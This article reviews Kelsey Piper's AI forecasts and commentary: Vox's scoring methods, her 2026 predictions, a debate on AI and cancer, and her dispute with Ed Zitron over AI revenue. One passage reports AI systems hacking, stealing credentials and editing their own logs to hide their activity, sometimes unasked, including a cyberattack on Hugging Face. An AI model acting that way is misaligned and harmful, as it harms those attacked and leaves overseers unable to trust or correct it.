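# Kelsey Piper's AI commentary and forecasts at The Argument, 2025–2026

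## Piper's AI writing and forecast record at Vox

Kelsey Piper is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence, technology, science and politics. She joined the news site Vox in September 2018 and wrote for Future Perfect, a section started that year to cover AI and other global risks. In August 2025 she became a staff writer at The Argument, a new magazine of liberal opinion and reporting. At both publications she has written for general readers about how capable AI systems are, how quickly they are improving and how dangerous they might become.

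Future Perfect's writers also published predictions at the start of each year, with a probability for each, and graded them at the end of the year, which few newsrooms do. This record helps very little in assessing Piper's judgment on AI, because hardly any of the AI predictions can be traced to her.

### From Vox to The Argument

Piper's biography at Vox described Future Perfect as an "effective altruism-inspired section on the world's biggest challenges". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good, and its influence explains why Piper covered AI alongside vaccines and factory farms. Leo and Pablo, in *Kelsey Piper*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, count more than 300 articles by August 2022. They single out one from February 2020, when the United States had fewer than a dozen confirmed cases of COVID-19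 and many outlets were dismissing the virus. Piper wrote that it might become a global pandemic and that an early response mattered. This was a good forecast, but admirers tend to remember such successes, and encyclopedia entries rarely include a forecaster's misses.

The Argument launched on August 18, 2025. Its founder and editor, Jerusalem Demsas, had left The Atlantic a few weeks earlier. Tani (2025), in *The left gets a new publication*, reported that Demsas wanted to counter the populist right by strengthening the case for modern liberalism, and that the magazine started with two staff writers, Piper and Jordan Weissmann, formerly of Semafor. Demsas had raised about $4 million at a $20 million valuation from investors including Arnold Ventures, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has long funded research on AI safety, so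 its investment is relevant to the magazine's AI coverage.

The Argument lists the governance of AI among its coverage areas and describes its approach as "We aim to persuade, not preach; argue, not just diagnose." This changed Piper's job somewhat, because Future Perfect had mostly asked her to explain, while the new magazine wanted her to take a side. Paying subscribers get at least five articles a week, and free readers get one or two. The Argument's *The Team* lists her subjects as AI, tech, science and politics. By September 2025 she was writing about superintelligence for the magazine, in a book review, and she later published forecasts for 2026.

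### What Piper argued about AI at Vox

Vox published Piper's best-known piece on AI, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, on December 21, 2018, about three months after she arrived. Piper (2018) worked through nine questions, arguing roughly that AI had made real progress in playing games, generating images and translating, and that it might come to surpass people in these and other domains. She wrote that systems that learn from very large amounts of data sometimes reach a goal by a route their designers did not foresee, so they become harder to predict as they become more sophisticated. She also raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

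Much of the argument depends on that last step, recursive self-improvement. If systems improve slowly and only through human effort, people have time to notice and correct bad behavior in a weak system before a strong one exists. That time may shrink to very little if the systems take over improving themselves. Someone who doubts that this will happen can therefore accept everything Piper wrote about unpredictable software and still think the danger is manageable.

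*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* opens by quoting Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, then reports that many AI researchers believe advanced systems "if deployed carelessly, could end all life on earth". This careful claim includes a condition but no date or probability, so the explainer can't serve as a resolvable forecast, meaning a prediction worded so that anyone can later say whether it came true. Readers can still ask whether its reasoning has held up. The EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course of readings in effective altruism, put it first in its unit on risks from AI, and Leo and Pablo record that many people praised it as rigorous and accessible.

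By late 2024, the press was debating whether AI was still getting better. That November, the technology outlet The Information reported that improvement had slowed sharply and that OpenAI and its competitors were changing strategy. Until then, the companies had been able to make their systems better at almost everything by making them bigger. Piper took up the question the next month, under the subheading "Maybe — but it matters much less than you think."

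In *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, Piper (2025) observed that leading models were reaching or passing human scores on the standard tests. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines). Once a model scores close to the maximum, a better model cannot score much higher, so a chart of the results flattens even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Piper argued that progress had become less visible to casual observers because the gains now came in specialized areas. She attributed AI's growing effect on the world to falling costs, better interfaces and stronger reasoning.

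Saturated tests make it harder to show either that AI progress has stopped or that it continues. Piper's positive evidence was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model whose results were hard to reconcile with claims that progress had stalled. Her argument was closer to a prediction than anything in the 2018 explainer, since a reader who believed it in January 2025 would have expected another year of large gains. But she was describing a trend and did not forecast a specific number.

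Piper's last long public statement of her views before the move was an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, recorded on February 13, 2025 and released in March. That week Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that the United States would pursue "AI opportunity" in place of "AI safety", reversing what Kamala Harris had said as vice president in London in November 2023. Reason's *Kelsey Piper* opens with that contrast, then covers government oversight, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and ideological bias in models. The chapters on competition with China, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, take up almost 16 minutes, the one on work and mass unemployment more than 12, and the one on the risk of superintelligence three. Piper had written the 2018 explainer, but most of this interview, which ran over an hour, was about politics and economics. When the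 recording was about a month old, Reason attached a note to the episode saying that some claims about what the models could do were already out of date.

### How Future Perfect made and scored its forecasts

By the team's count, Future Perfect's *23 things we think will happen in 2023* was the fourth yearly list in a row and Vox's *26 things we think will happen in 2026* was the seventh, so the practice continued after Piper left. Both counts start from 2020, but there seems to have been an earlier set, because the forecasting platform Metaculus refers to a Vox article assessing predictions for 2019. The stated purpose was training, and the 2023 introduction quotes Dylan Matthews, one of the founding forecasters, on the skills that matter, including "thinking numerically, being open to changing your mind" and practicing.

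In the early years the forecasters were Matthews, Piper and Sigal Samuel. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has also published yearly predictions, called them the first professional journalists its author knew of to do something like this. Its *Predictions For 2022* took some questions from Vox's list for that year. Metaculus turned the 2020 and 2021 lists into public questions so anyone could forecast alongside the three.

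Walsh and Matthews (2025) explain in *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* that the team worded every forecast as a statement that something would happen and gave it a probability. A forecast was correct if its probability was above 50 percent and the event happened, or below 50 percent and the event did not happen. Any other forecast was incorrect, unless the facts were not yet in, in which case the team marked it undecided.

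The team made 25 forecasts for 2025 and marked 19 correct and four incorrect. The other two could not yet be scored. Matthews had given a 20 percent chance that Argentina's yearly inflation would come in below 30 percent. The latest figure, for October, was 31.3 percent, and the deciding figure was not yet out. Matthews conceded that the forecast had been much too confident whatever the result. Marina Bolotnikova had given a 30 percent chance that new federal dietary guidelines would tell Americans to avoid ultra-processed foods, but the government delayed the guidelines until January. The hit rate, meaning the share of scored forecasts on the right side of 50 percent, was therefore 83 percent (19 of 23). Walsh and Matthews report .800 because they count each undecided forecast as half a win, following the convention of sports tables.

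The team's forecasts were less accurate in earlier years. Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021), in *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*, reported a hit rate of 59 percent and attributed some of the successes to luck, such as the Democrats' win in the Georgia Senate runoffs. For 2023, the team counted 14 right and 7 wrong, a hit rate of 67 percent.

Those figures are not good evidence that the team steadily improved, because the forecasters chose their own questions and a hit rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Ten of the 19 correct calls for 2025 were events that the team thought unlikely and that did not occur, such as Congress abolishing the Department of Education, which was given a 5 percent chance. Matthews admitted that it had not taken much courage to predict that Donald Trump would be more disliked than liked. A call can also be correct without much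 understanding behind it. Kenny Torrella gave a 55 percent chance that sales of antibiotics for livestock would rise by at least 0.5 percent. They rose 15.8 percent, and the scorecard counts his forecast as correct.

### What a hit rate leaves out

The larger problem is that the rule uses the probabilities only to determine which side a writer picked. If one writer gives an event a 60 percent chance, another gives it 95 percent, and it happens, each gets one correct call, although the second writer told readers much more. The usual remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Here the first writer scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 and the second scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025. If the event had not happened, the more confident writer would have scored worse,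 at about 0.90 compared with 0.36.

Vox did not publish Brier scores in its 2025 review, but the probabilities and results are all there, and over the 23 scored forecasts they work out at about 0.155. Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. More than half of the team's total penalty comes from the four misses:

| Forecast for 2025 | Probability | What happened | Squared gap |
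|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire in Ukraine | 75% | No | 0.5625 |
| Bitcoin passes $200,000 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A betting scandal leads to an All-Star's suspension | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Max Verstappen wins the Formula 1 title | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The betting scandal shows how crude the rule is. Dylan Scott had put the chance at 30 percent. Forecasts are calibrated if, over many of them, events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. A rough check is possible for 2025. Adding up the probabilities of the 11 scored events that the team thought unlikely gives two or three expected occurrences, and one happened. For the 12 events it thought likely, the total is about eight, and nine happened. The team was, if anything, slightly too timid, though with 23 forecasts a gap of that size could easily be chance.

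### The AI forecasts that carry Piper's name

None of this can be applied to Piper without forecasts of her own, and there are almost none on AI. No entry in the 2025 review credits her. Matthews, Piper and Samuel share the byline on the lists for 2020, 2021 and 2022, the last of which is titled *22 things we think will happen in 2022*. On Metaculus's version of the 2020 list, the question closest to AI is whether at least three more cities would ban facial recognition, which concerns city politics more than the technology.

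The one clear case left is a forecast from the 2021 list, as Metaculus reproduces it, that "An AI breakthrough will lead to a game-changing advance in biology." Metaculus doesn't give the probability or the result, or say which of the three wrote it. The wording, at least in this short form, is also open to interpretation. In July 2021 the AI company DeepMind released a large public database of protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. A generous judge could have called that release game-changing immediately, while a strict one might have waited for it to lead to a new medicine.

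Her colleagues' AI forecasts are easier to pin down, but they should not be counted as part of her record. Bryan Walsh wrongly expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 in 2024; Radical Blog (2024) was still describing "persistent delays" at the end of the year. For 2025, Matthews gave a 30 percent chance that a major lab would formally claim to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as able as people across most kinds of intellectual work. No lab did, so the forecast was correct, with a squared error of 0.09. It could be settled because it concerned a public claim and Matthews had listed in advance the companies that would count. The list covered only Western firms, however, and after DeepSeek's sudden rise to prominence in early 2025, Matthews realized that it should have included Chinese ones too.

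Piper was still at Vox for the staff forecast lists of 2023 and 2024 and may have written some of their AI items, but the author, probability and result can't all be traced for any of them. That leaves one shared forecast with no known probability, which is too little to compute a Brier score for Piper on AI. The team's 83 percent for 2025 can't be used instead because she wrote none of the forecasts credited in it.

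## Piper's forecasts for 2026 and what happened

Piper published a set of forecasts for 2026 on December 29, 2025, four months after joining The Argument, this time without co-authors. *AI predictions for 2026* (Piper, 2025), whose full title includes the phrase "The flood is coming", lists her two broadest forecasts first: "The digital world will be transformed", but "Your day-to-day life will be basically the same."

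Any more specific forecasts are behind The Argument's paywall, and no podcast or other writer seems to have repeated them. A non-subscriber therefore can't tell how many there are or whether Piper gave them probabilities, and can assess only the two headline forecasts.

### Starting from the year before

Piper wrote that a good forecaster starts with the past rather than the future, and she asked readers to note down how they thought AI had changed during 2025. She said most people could not name a single change, although the technology had improved massively.

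Her example was image generation. She compared images made from the same prompts by Midjourney V 6.1, the best widely available image model on January 1, 2025, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, which she considered the best at the end of the year. One prompt asked for four children crowded around a laptop on a couch, in varied and absurd postures, with some perched on the back of the couch. For the picture at the top of the article, she asked Nano Banana Pro for five children on a playground, at least one hanging upside down, with gravity acting correctly and every pole reaching the ground. Requests like these are hard because the model has to fit bodies and objects together, and anyone can see when it fails.

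The comparison also explains how Piper could make both headline forecasts at once. If AI improved a great deal in 2025 and most people's lives went on as before, the same could easily happen again. But a few pictures that Piper chose can't show how large the improvement was, or whether other kinds of AI improved as much.

### The digital world

The best evidence for the first forecast comes from programming. In February 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted another programmer as saying that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps, "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The programmer acknowledged exceptions but thought the agents could now get through long tasks, and that this was extremely disruptive to the usual way of working.

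That is one person's impression, though a specific one. The jump came in December 2025, so it was already happening when Piper published at the end of that month. She deserves somewhat more credit for predicting that it would continue and spread than for predicting the jump itself.

Adoption figures suggest that AI did spread. In the spring, in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Piper wrote that about 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a contract with one of the leading AI startups. By September, in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) was describing a different sort of change. AI systems could now do things that included carrying out elaborate hacks, stealing user credentials from other companies and editing their own logs to conceal their activities, and they sometimes did these things unasked. Her example was a large cyberattack on Hugging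 Face, which hosts open-source AI models. This is also a change to the digital world, though probably not the one that readers of her forecast expected.

On any ordinary reading, the first forecast was right about programming. It is much harder to judge whether it was right about the digital world as a whole, because Piper's headline gives no threshold for "transformed". A person who uses the internet mainly for email and shopping might have noticed very little change. A forecast that AI would write more than half of the new code at a named company by December 31 would have been narrower, but two people who disagreed about AI could have agreed on whether it came true.

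### Daily life

The second forecast has a similar problem, since the answer depends on whose life is meant and what counts as a change. According to The Argument, more than half of Americans were using chatbots at least once a week by the spring, and someone could fairly call that a change in daily life. Piper might disagree, because the chores she gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were ones a parent would have done anyway, only more slowly. Claude worked out which books in a set were missing from the school library and where to buy them cheaply, identified the soccer club that practiced at the local recreation center, and designed robot-themed handwriting exercises for a kindergartner.

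Economic measures give a firmer test. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and reported in late October that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. At the end of 2025, workers were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks, a small share but more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

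Piper's two forecasts are also easier to reconcile given how few people do the work that changed most. About 1.9 million Americans worked in software in 2024, a little over 1 percent of the country's workers. Their jobs could change completely without much effect on a national average. That average could also hide real harm to a smaller group, such as graduates looking for a first programming job, for whom the year would not have been "basically the same."

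With a few weeks of 2026 left, the second forecast looks right for most people. It was the safer of the two because it agreed with the consensus. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The debate about science and cancer

Piper took the skeptical side of a live debate with Demsas, her editor, in San Francisco on May 13, 2026. The magazine had announced the question as whether AI was actually changing how science gets done, or whether this was "a very expensive illusion." The debate was narrower. The marquee read "Can AI Cure Cancer?", according to Slow Boring, a newsletter that also carried the recording, and the public accounts of Piper's argument are about cancer.

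Piper based her case on the difference between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not. Large language models are good at the first kind. Software passes or fails its tests, often within seconds, so a model can try repeatedly and learn from the results. Finding out whether a treatment helps patients can take years of trials, and Piper argued that cancer research is full of questions that nobody can check quickly. She therefore expected progress in curing cancer to continue at roughly the rate of the last 40 years.

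Piper did not think this made AI a failure. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), she gave the example of a cloud computing product she had seen on a billboard, which would cure nothing but was still useful. "The world is good because of lots of things that are small", she said.

Demsas was cautiously optimistic, mainly because of early detection. Nearly everyone whose breast cancer has not spread survives for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. AI is good at recognizing patterns in scans, so it could save many lives by finding tumors sooner, even if it never discovers a drug. The episode's notes cite the MASAI trial, in which AI detection software contributed to a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Early detection is a good reply to Piper's objection because doctors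 can check whether a scan showed a tumor much sooner than they can establish whether a new therapy works.

The notes also contain support for Piper's view. Existing drugs cure about 95 percent of hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. If people go without existing cures, faster discovery will help less than its promoters suggest.

Piper also mistakenly said on stage that about 25 percent of adults were up to date with their recommended cancer screenings, and the magazine corrected the error. In the 2021 survey behind the figure, about 25 percent were *not* up to date with screening for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer. Roughly three times as many people were up to date as she said, so there is less to gain from persuading more people to get screened.

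In September, AI solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A skeptical answer to the debate's announced question would have been proved wrong for mathematics within four months. But that result is consistent with Piper's distinction. Mathematics is about as verifiable as research gets, because a computer can check a proof line by line, so her distinction would lead one to expect AI to succeed there before it succeeded in medicine. Her forecast about cancer will stay open for years, since researchers need time to see whether patients are living longer.

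The mathematics also left some doubt about how much AI was contributing to science. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians felt they were not learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. A solved problem is usually valuable partly for the ideas others can take from it, and two weeks after the announcement mathematicians had not found many.

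### Forecasters who gave numbers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a much more precise set of predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished. For the main quantities Cotra gave a median, meaning a value that the result was equally likely to land above or below, and a range with a one-in-five chance of a result beyond either end. Three of the forecasts can already be compared with events:

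| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Cotra's estimate | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion (range $60–300 billion) | OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion by July |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems | About 80% | 94% by September |
| AI writes, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in math or theoretical computer science | About 20% likely | Yes |

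Revenue will probably finish above Piper's median and within her range, although the result depends on December's sales, multiplied by 12. Her FrontierMath estimate was too low. Her forecast about research papers was a clear miss. She gave a 20 percent chance to something that happened, for a Brier penalty of 0.64, larger than for any single miss on Vox's list for 2025.

Cotra also made a testable prediction about daily life. She expected that by the end of 2026, AI would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the piñata, but not a typical wedding for 100. Cotra gave probabilities for several drastic changes by the end of the year rather than claiming that life would stay the same. For example, the post gives a 10 percent chance of the near-complete automation of AI research and a 0.5 percent chance of an unrecoverable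 loss of control over AI. These figures are more informative than "basically the same" because they show how likely Cotra thought each change was.

Cotra's errors in the table were typical. Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little from AI over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated its progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The most extreme case was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

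The evidence for 2025 alone is less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they were 20 points too low. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue ($17 billion, against an actual $30.5 billion). So people predicted the next year's test scores fairly well, but they did worse over longer periods and worse still on what the systems would achieve outside the tests.

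Todd attributes part of his error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Piper's recommendation to start from the most recent year would have helped, because it gives the old trend less weight.

### Who keeps score

Piper's headline forecasts for 2026 are much looser than the ones she helped write at Vox, and looser than Cotra's. Cotra set a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 31. Sage, the organization that ran the survey, decided the outcomes of the 2025 forecasts. For the less clear-cut 2026 forecasts, Cotra plans to rely on friends who know the current systems well.

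Piper's two headline forecasts include no probabilities, so they cannot be given a Brier score, and no details of who will judge them or how. Under Vox's rule, a sympathetic judge would probably mark both correct. Piper may still review them, since the year is not over. The subscriber-only part of the article may contain forecasts that are easier to grade, but only subscribers could check her grading of those against the original text, whereas anyone could check Vox's grading.

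## Piper's dispute with AI sceptics over usefulness and revenue

Less than three weeks before she published her forecasts for 2026, Piper reviewed other people's forecasts for 2025. Many had done badly, which Piper (2025) attributed in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* to hatred of AI. She found the hatred understandable, but wrote that it "makes you really bad at predicting" AI, because people who dislike AI tend to assume that it must also be incompetent or useless.

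Piper argued that whether AI is good and whether it works are separate questions. An illustrator may be right that companies built their image generators on plagiarized work, but that doesn't mean the next generator will draw badly. If it draws well, the illustrator has more to lose. Piper wrote that enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they assume that because they like technology, AI will make everyone richer without much disruption. She preferred a chart drawn from work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, with one line for unimaginable wealth, one for human extinction and one for ordinary growth. She called it almost comically unhelpful, but more honest than a forecast based on sympathy.

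The article's free opening does not list the forecasts Piper reviewed, so only subscribers can check whether the people who hated AI did worse than everyone else. Dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because Todd's later review found that superforecasters and AI experts had also expected too little, and there is no sign that hostility caused their errors.

### The case against Ed Zitron

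In the spring of 2026, Piper challenged Ed Zitron, a technology columnist whose newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, reportedly has 80,000 subscribers. He is probably the most prolific advocate of the view that AI is a bubble, meaning that investment in it exceeds what its revenue can ever repay. In her essay for The Argument, *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Piper granted that this had seemed plausible to her too in 2024. She compared it to the dot-com boom, when Pets.com failed even though the internet later became even bigger than investors had hoped. GPT-4 was exciting mainly for what it suggested later models might do, and if those had disappointed, some AI companies would probably have gone bankrupt.

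In *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, published in March 2024, Zitron drew his evidence largely from businesses. He quoted Salesforce's finance chief, who expected no material contribution from the company's AI products that year. He noted that the consulting firm KPMG had bought 47,000 subscriptions to Microsoft's AI assistant without working out how much value its staff got from it. He argued that nobody could fix hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), that progress had "unquestionably slowed", and that AI had "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes."

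That deadline passed at the end of 2024. Piper mainly objects that Zitron was wrong about AI progress and that the rest of his case depended on that claim. An expensive tool may be a good investment if it improves quickly, but it is a bad one if it can't improve. By 2026, she wrote, GPT-4-level performance cost about a thousandth of what it had at launch, many more businesses were paying for AI, and OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month.

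The cost figure is plausible. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a thousandfold drop since then is roughly tenfold a year. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 50-fold in a typical year, which would make Piper's figure conservative. Lower prices make more uses worth paying for, but they don't guarantee a profit. OpenAI's total bill for running its models quadrupled in 2025, to $8.4 billion, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 percent.

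Piper's evidence on business use is weaker. Her figure for Fortune 500 contracts doesn't show how much those companies use AI, because a contract can be small, or a precaution like KPMG's. But she also pointed out that Claude now powers Amazon's customer service bot, which is a fair answer to Zitron's complaint that he could find no real examples of businesses doing things with it.

### The accusation of fraud

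Zitron doubted the revenue figures. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud, and said he would bet, without proof, that OpenAI counted free usage as sales. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to as much as $2.5 billion in April. Piper said that alleging fraud was "basically an admission" that the economic argument no longer worked.

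Anthropic has since published revenue figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing. These are much better evidence than a press release, because a company that invents sales in a prospectus risks prosecution. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's revenue was $11.6 billion from April to June, an average of almost $3.9 billion a month. A figure of $2.5 billion for April is easily consistent with that total. The prospectus does not rule out Zitron's other suggestion, that Anthropic's customers were caught up in a "token-burning psychosis", because a mania would produce real revenue too.

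OpenAI's figures are less clear. In October the company put its annualized revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, at about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributed the higher figure to media reports and the gap to a difference in method. Either way, OpenAI's announcements deserve some suspicion, but $50 billion is still about twice the pace that Zitron had rejected in the spring.

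Piper overstated her case in one respect. In a footnote, she wrote that Zitron consistently argues that the planned data centers make sense only if demand grows faster than it realistically can, an economic argument that she thought "might well be true". She objected that he also counts delayed and canceled data centers against the industry, although building less would reduce the losses he predicts.

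### The argument Piper wanted

Piper thinks the case for an AI bubble has to be based on revenue projections. In her view, sceptics should accept that people pay for coding agents because the agents are useful, and then ask whether coding alone is a large enough market to repay the planned investment. She put American software salaries at around $250 billion a year and concluded that the market is probably too small if one is pessimistic about further improvement in AI.

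Piper cited Epoch AI as an example of better skepticism. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated OpenAI's revenue and costs for the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. The estimate had to include all of OpenAI's products because nobody outside the company has separate accounts for each model.

| OpenAI while GPT-5 was its main model | Estimate |
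|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Piper summarized the result as OpenAI making money on serving GPT-5, but too little to recover the cost of training it before the next model replaced it. Serving GPT-5 was profitable only if no costs besides computing are counted, which leaves about $2 billion. After salaries, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even, and the roughly one-fifth of revenue it owed Microsoft probably meant a loss. By any of these measures, OpenAI earned too little to recover the training cost in time. GPT-5 had little time to earn more, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

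The research figure is the least certain number in the table. Sevilla and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to assign research spending to a single model, and some of the $5 billion will have helped to build later ones. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same analysis counts against Zitron's claim that ChatGPT subscriptions are "deeply unprofitable". He had found people who used more than $1,000 of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan. Piper replied that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest guests. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on computing for paying users in 2025, when it took in about $13.1 billion. OpenAI was therefore making money on its typical paying user, at least before costs other than computing.

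Piper did not conclude from this that the companies would succeed. She wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a competition that "could easily bankrupt the loser", and that they release models slightly too fast to recover the cost of training them, mostly to keep up with each other. She was not very worried about this because consumers benefit from the race, unless it produces an AI that can kill everyone.

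### Zitron's record and his defense

Piper chose which of Zitron's predictions to quote, so a separate audit is useful. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without requesting right or wrong ones, then checked the original posts and removed any predictions that couldn't be settled. Luu judged that the remaining predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million.

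A critic on Reddit had counted Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years as a failure. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had predicted either a collapse or much more fundraising, and OpenAI did raise the money. Luu left this prediction out of the scoring because it was almost certain to come true. Vox's rule would have counted it as correct, so Zitron's record can't fairly be compared with Future Perfect's hit rate, which easy predictions helped to raise.

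The audit is one person's work, its tone is contemptuous, and Luu expects it to contain several errors, having already corrected a confusion between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. But it is unlikely to be wrong on the claim that mattered most to Piper, because Zitron himself, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, reminded readers of his warning that generative AI "had already peaked".

Nick Heer (2026) also took Piper's side in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, calling her frustration "entirely earned" despite considering The Argument "pretty mediocre". But Heer thought she had been too generous in treating Zitron as a skeptic, since a skeptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers.

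Zitron does not seem to have replied to Piper directly, but his other writing from 2026 gives some idea of his position. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (Where's Your Ed At), he granted that language models "are real and do some things" but maintained that they mostly do what they did at the start, with refinements. Zitron (2026), in *Bursting Bubbles*, complained that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". This complaint is reasonable for a financial prediction, because a bubble can last for years, but it doesn't support the claim that AI had peaked in March 2024, which the next generation of models refuted.

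Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (2026) also quotes Zitron telling Vanity Fair that language models, without "all of the insane financialization", are probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry". OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and Nolan's report on Anthropic. Zitron could answer that much of this money comes from the financialization he wants to remove, so his estimate is almost impossible to test.

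### Who pays for the investment

Piper wrote in her essay that she pays $100 a month for Claude because it is worth comfortably more than that to her. A reader raised a harder problem in a comment, asking why that should matter if society as a whole is paying far more than it gets back. The reader also complained that AI had not cured cancer or brought growth of 20 percent a year. Piper had promised neither, and a few weeks later she argued on stage that AI would not speed up cancer cures.

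The main objection is logically sound. Piper's subscription shows that Claude is worth its price to her, but it doesn't show that the price covers the cost, since investors can fund losses on a useful product for years.

OpenAI's accounts support the reader on this point. Landymore put the company's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cited a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. On either figure, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it received. Some of that spending paid for research on future models, so the total overstates the cost of serving today's customers.

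Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its operating loss $567 million, according to Nolan. In the previous quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million after research costs. That profit was better than the GPT-5 analysis would have suggested, though it lasted only one quarter. Anthropic blamed the return to a loss mainly on computing it had bought under expensive short-term deals. Its revenue growth also slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

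Piper's doubt about whether coding is a big enough market looks somewhat weaker than it did in the spring. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, more than a quarter of her figure for American software salaries, although it sells worldwide and not only to programmers. But its spending commitments have grown too, to about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at that pace.

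OpenAI also needs a lot of growth to meet its own projections. The Information reported that the company projected revenue of $284 billion for 2030, nearly six times its recent pace. That pace did not change between the end of September and the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the quarter was running almost 20 percent below internal projections. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Two flat months don't establish a trend, but the kind of skeptic Piper asked for would start with these numbers.

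Her essay hardly touches on borrowing, which has become a larger part of the risk. The Bank of England estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and around 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). In Piper's account of the dot-com crash, the losses fell on people who had bought shares. Debt spreads losses to lenders as well, including some who never meant to bet on AI.

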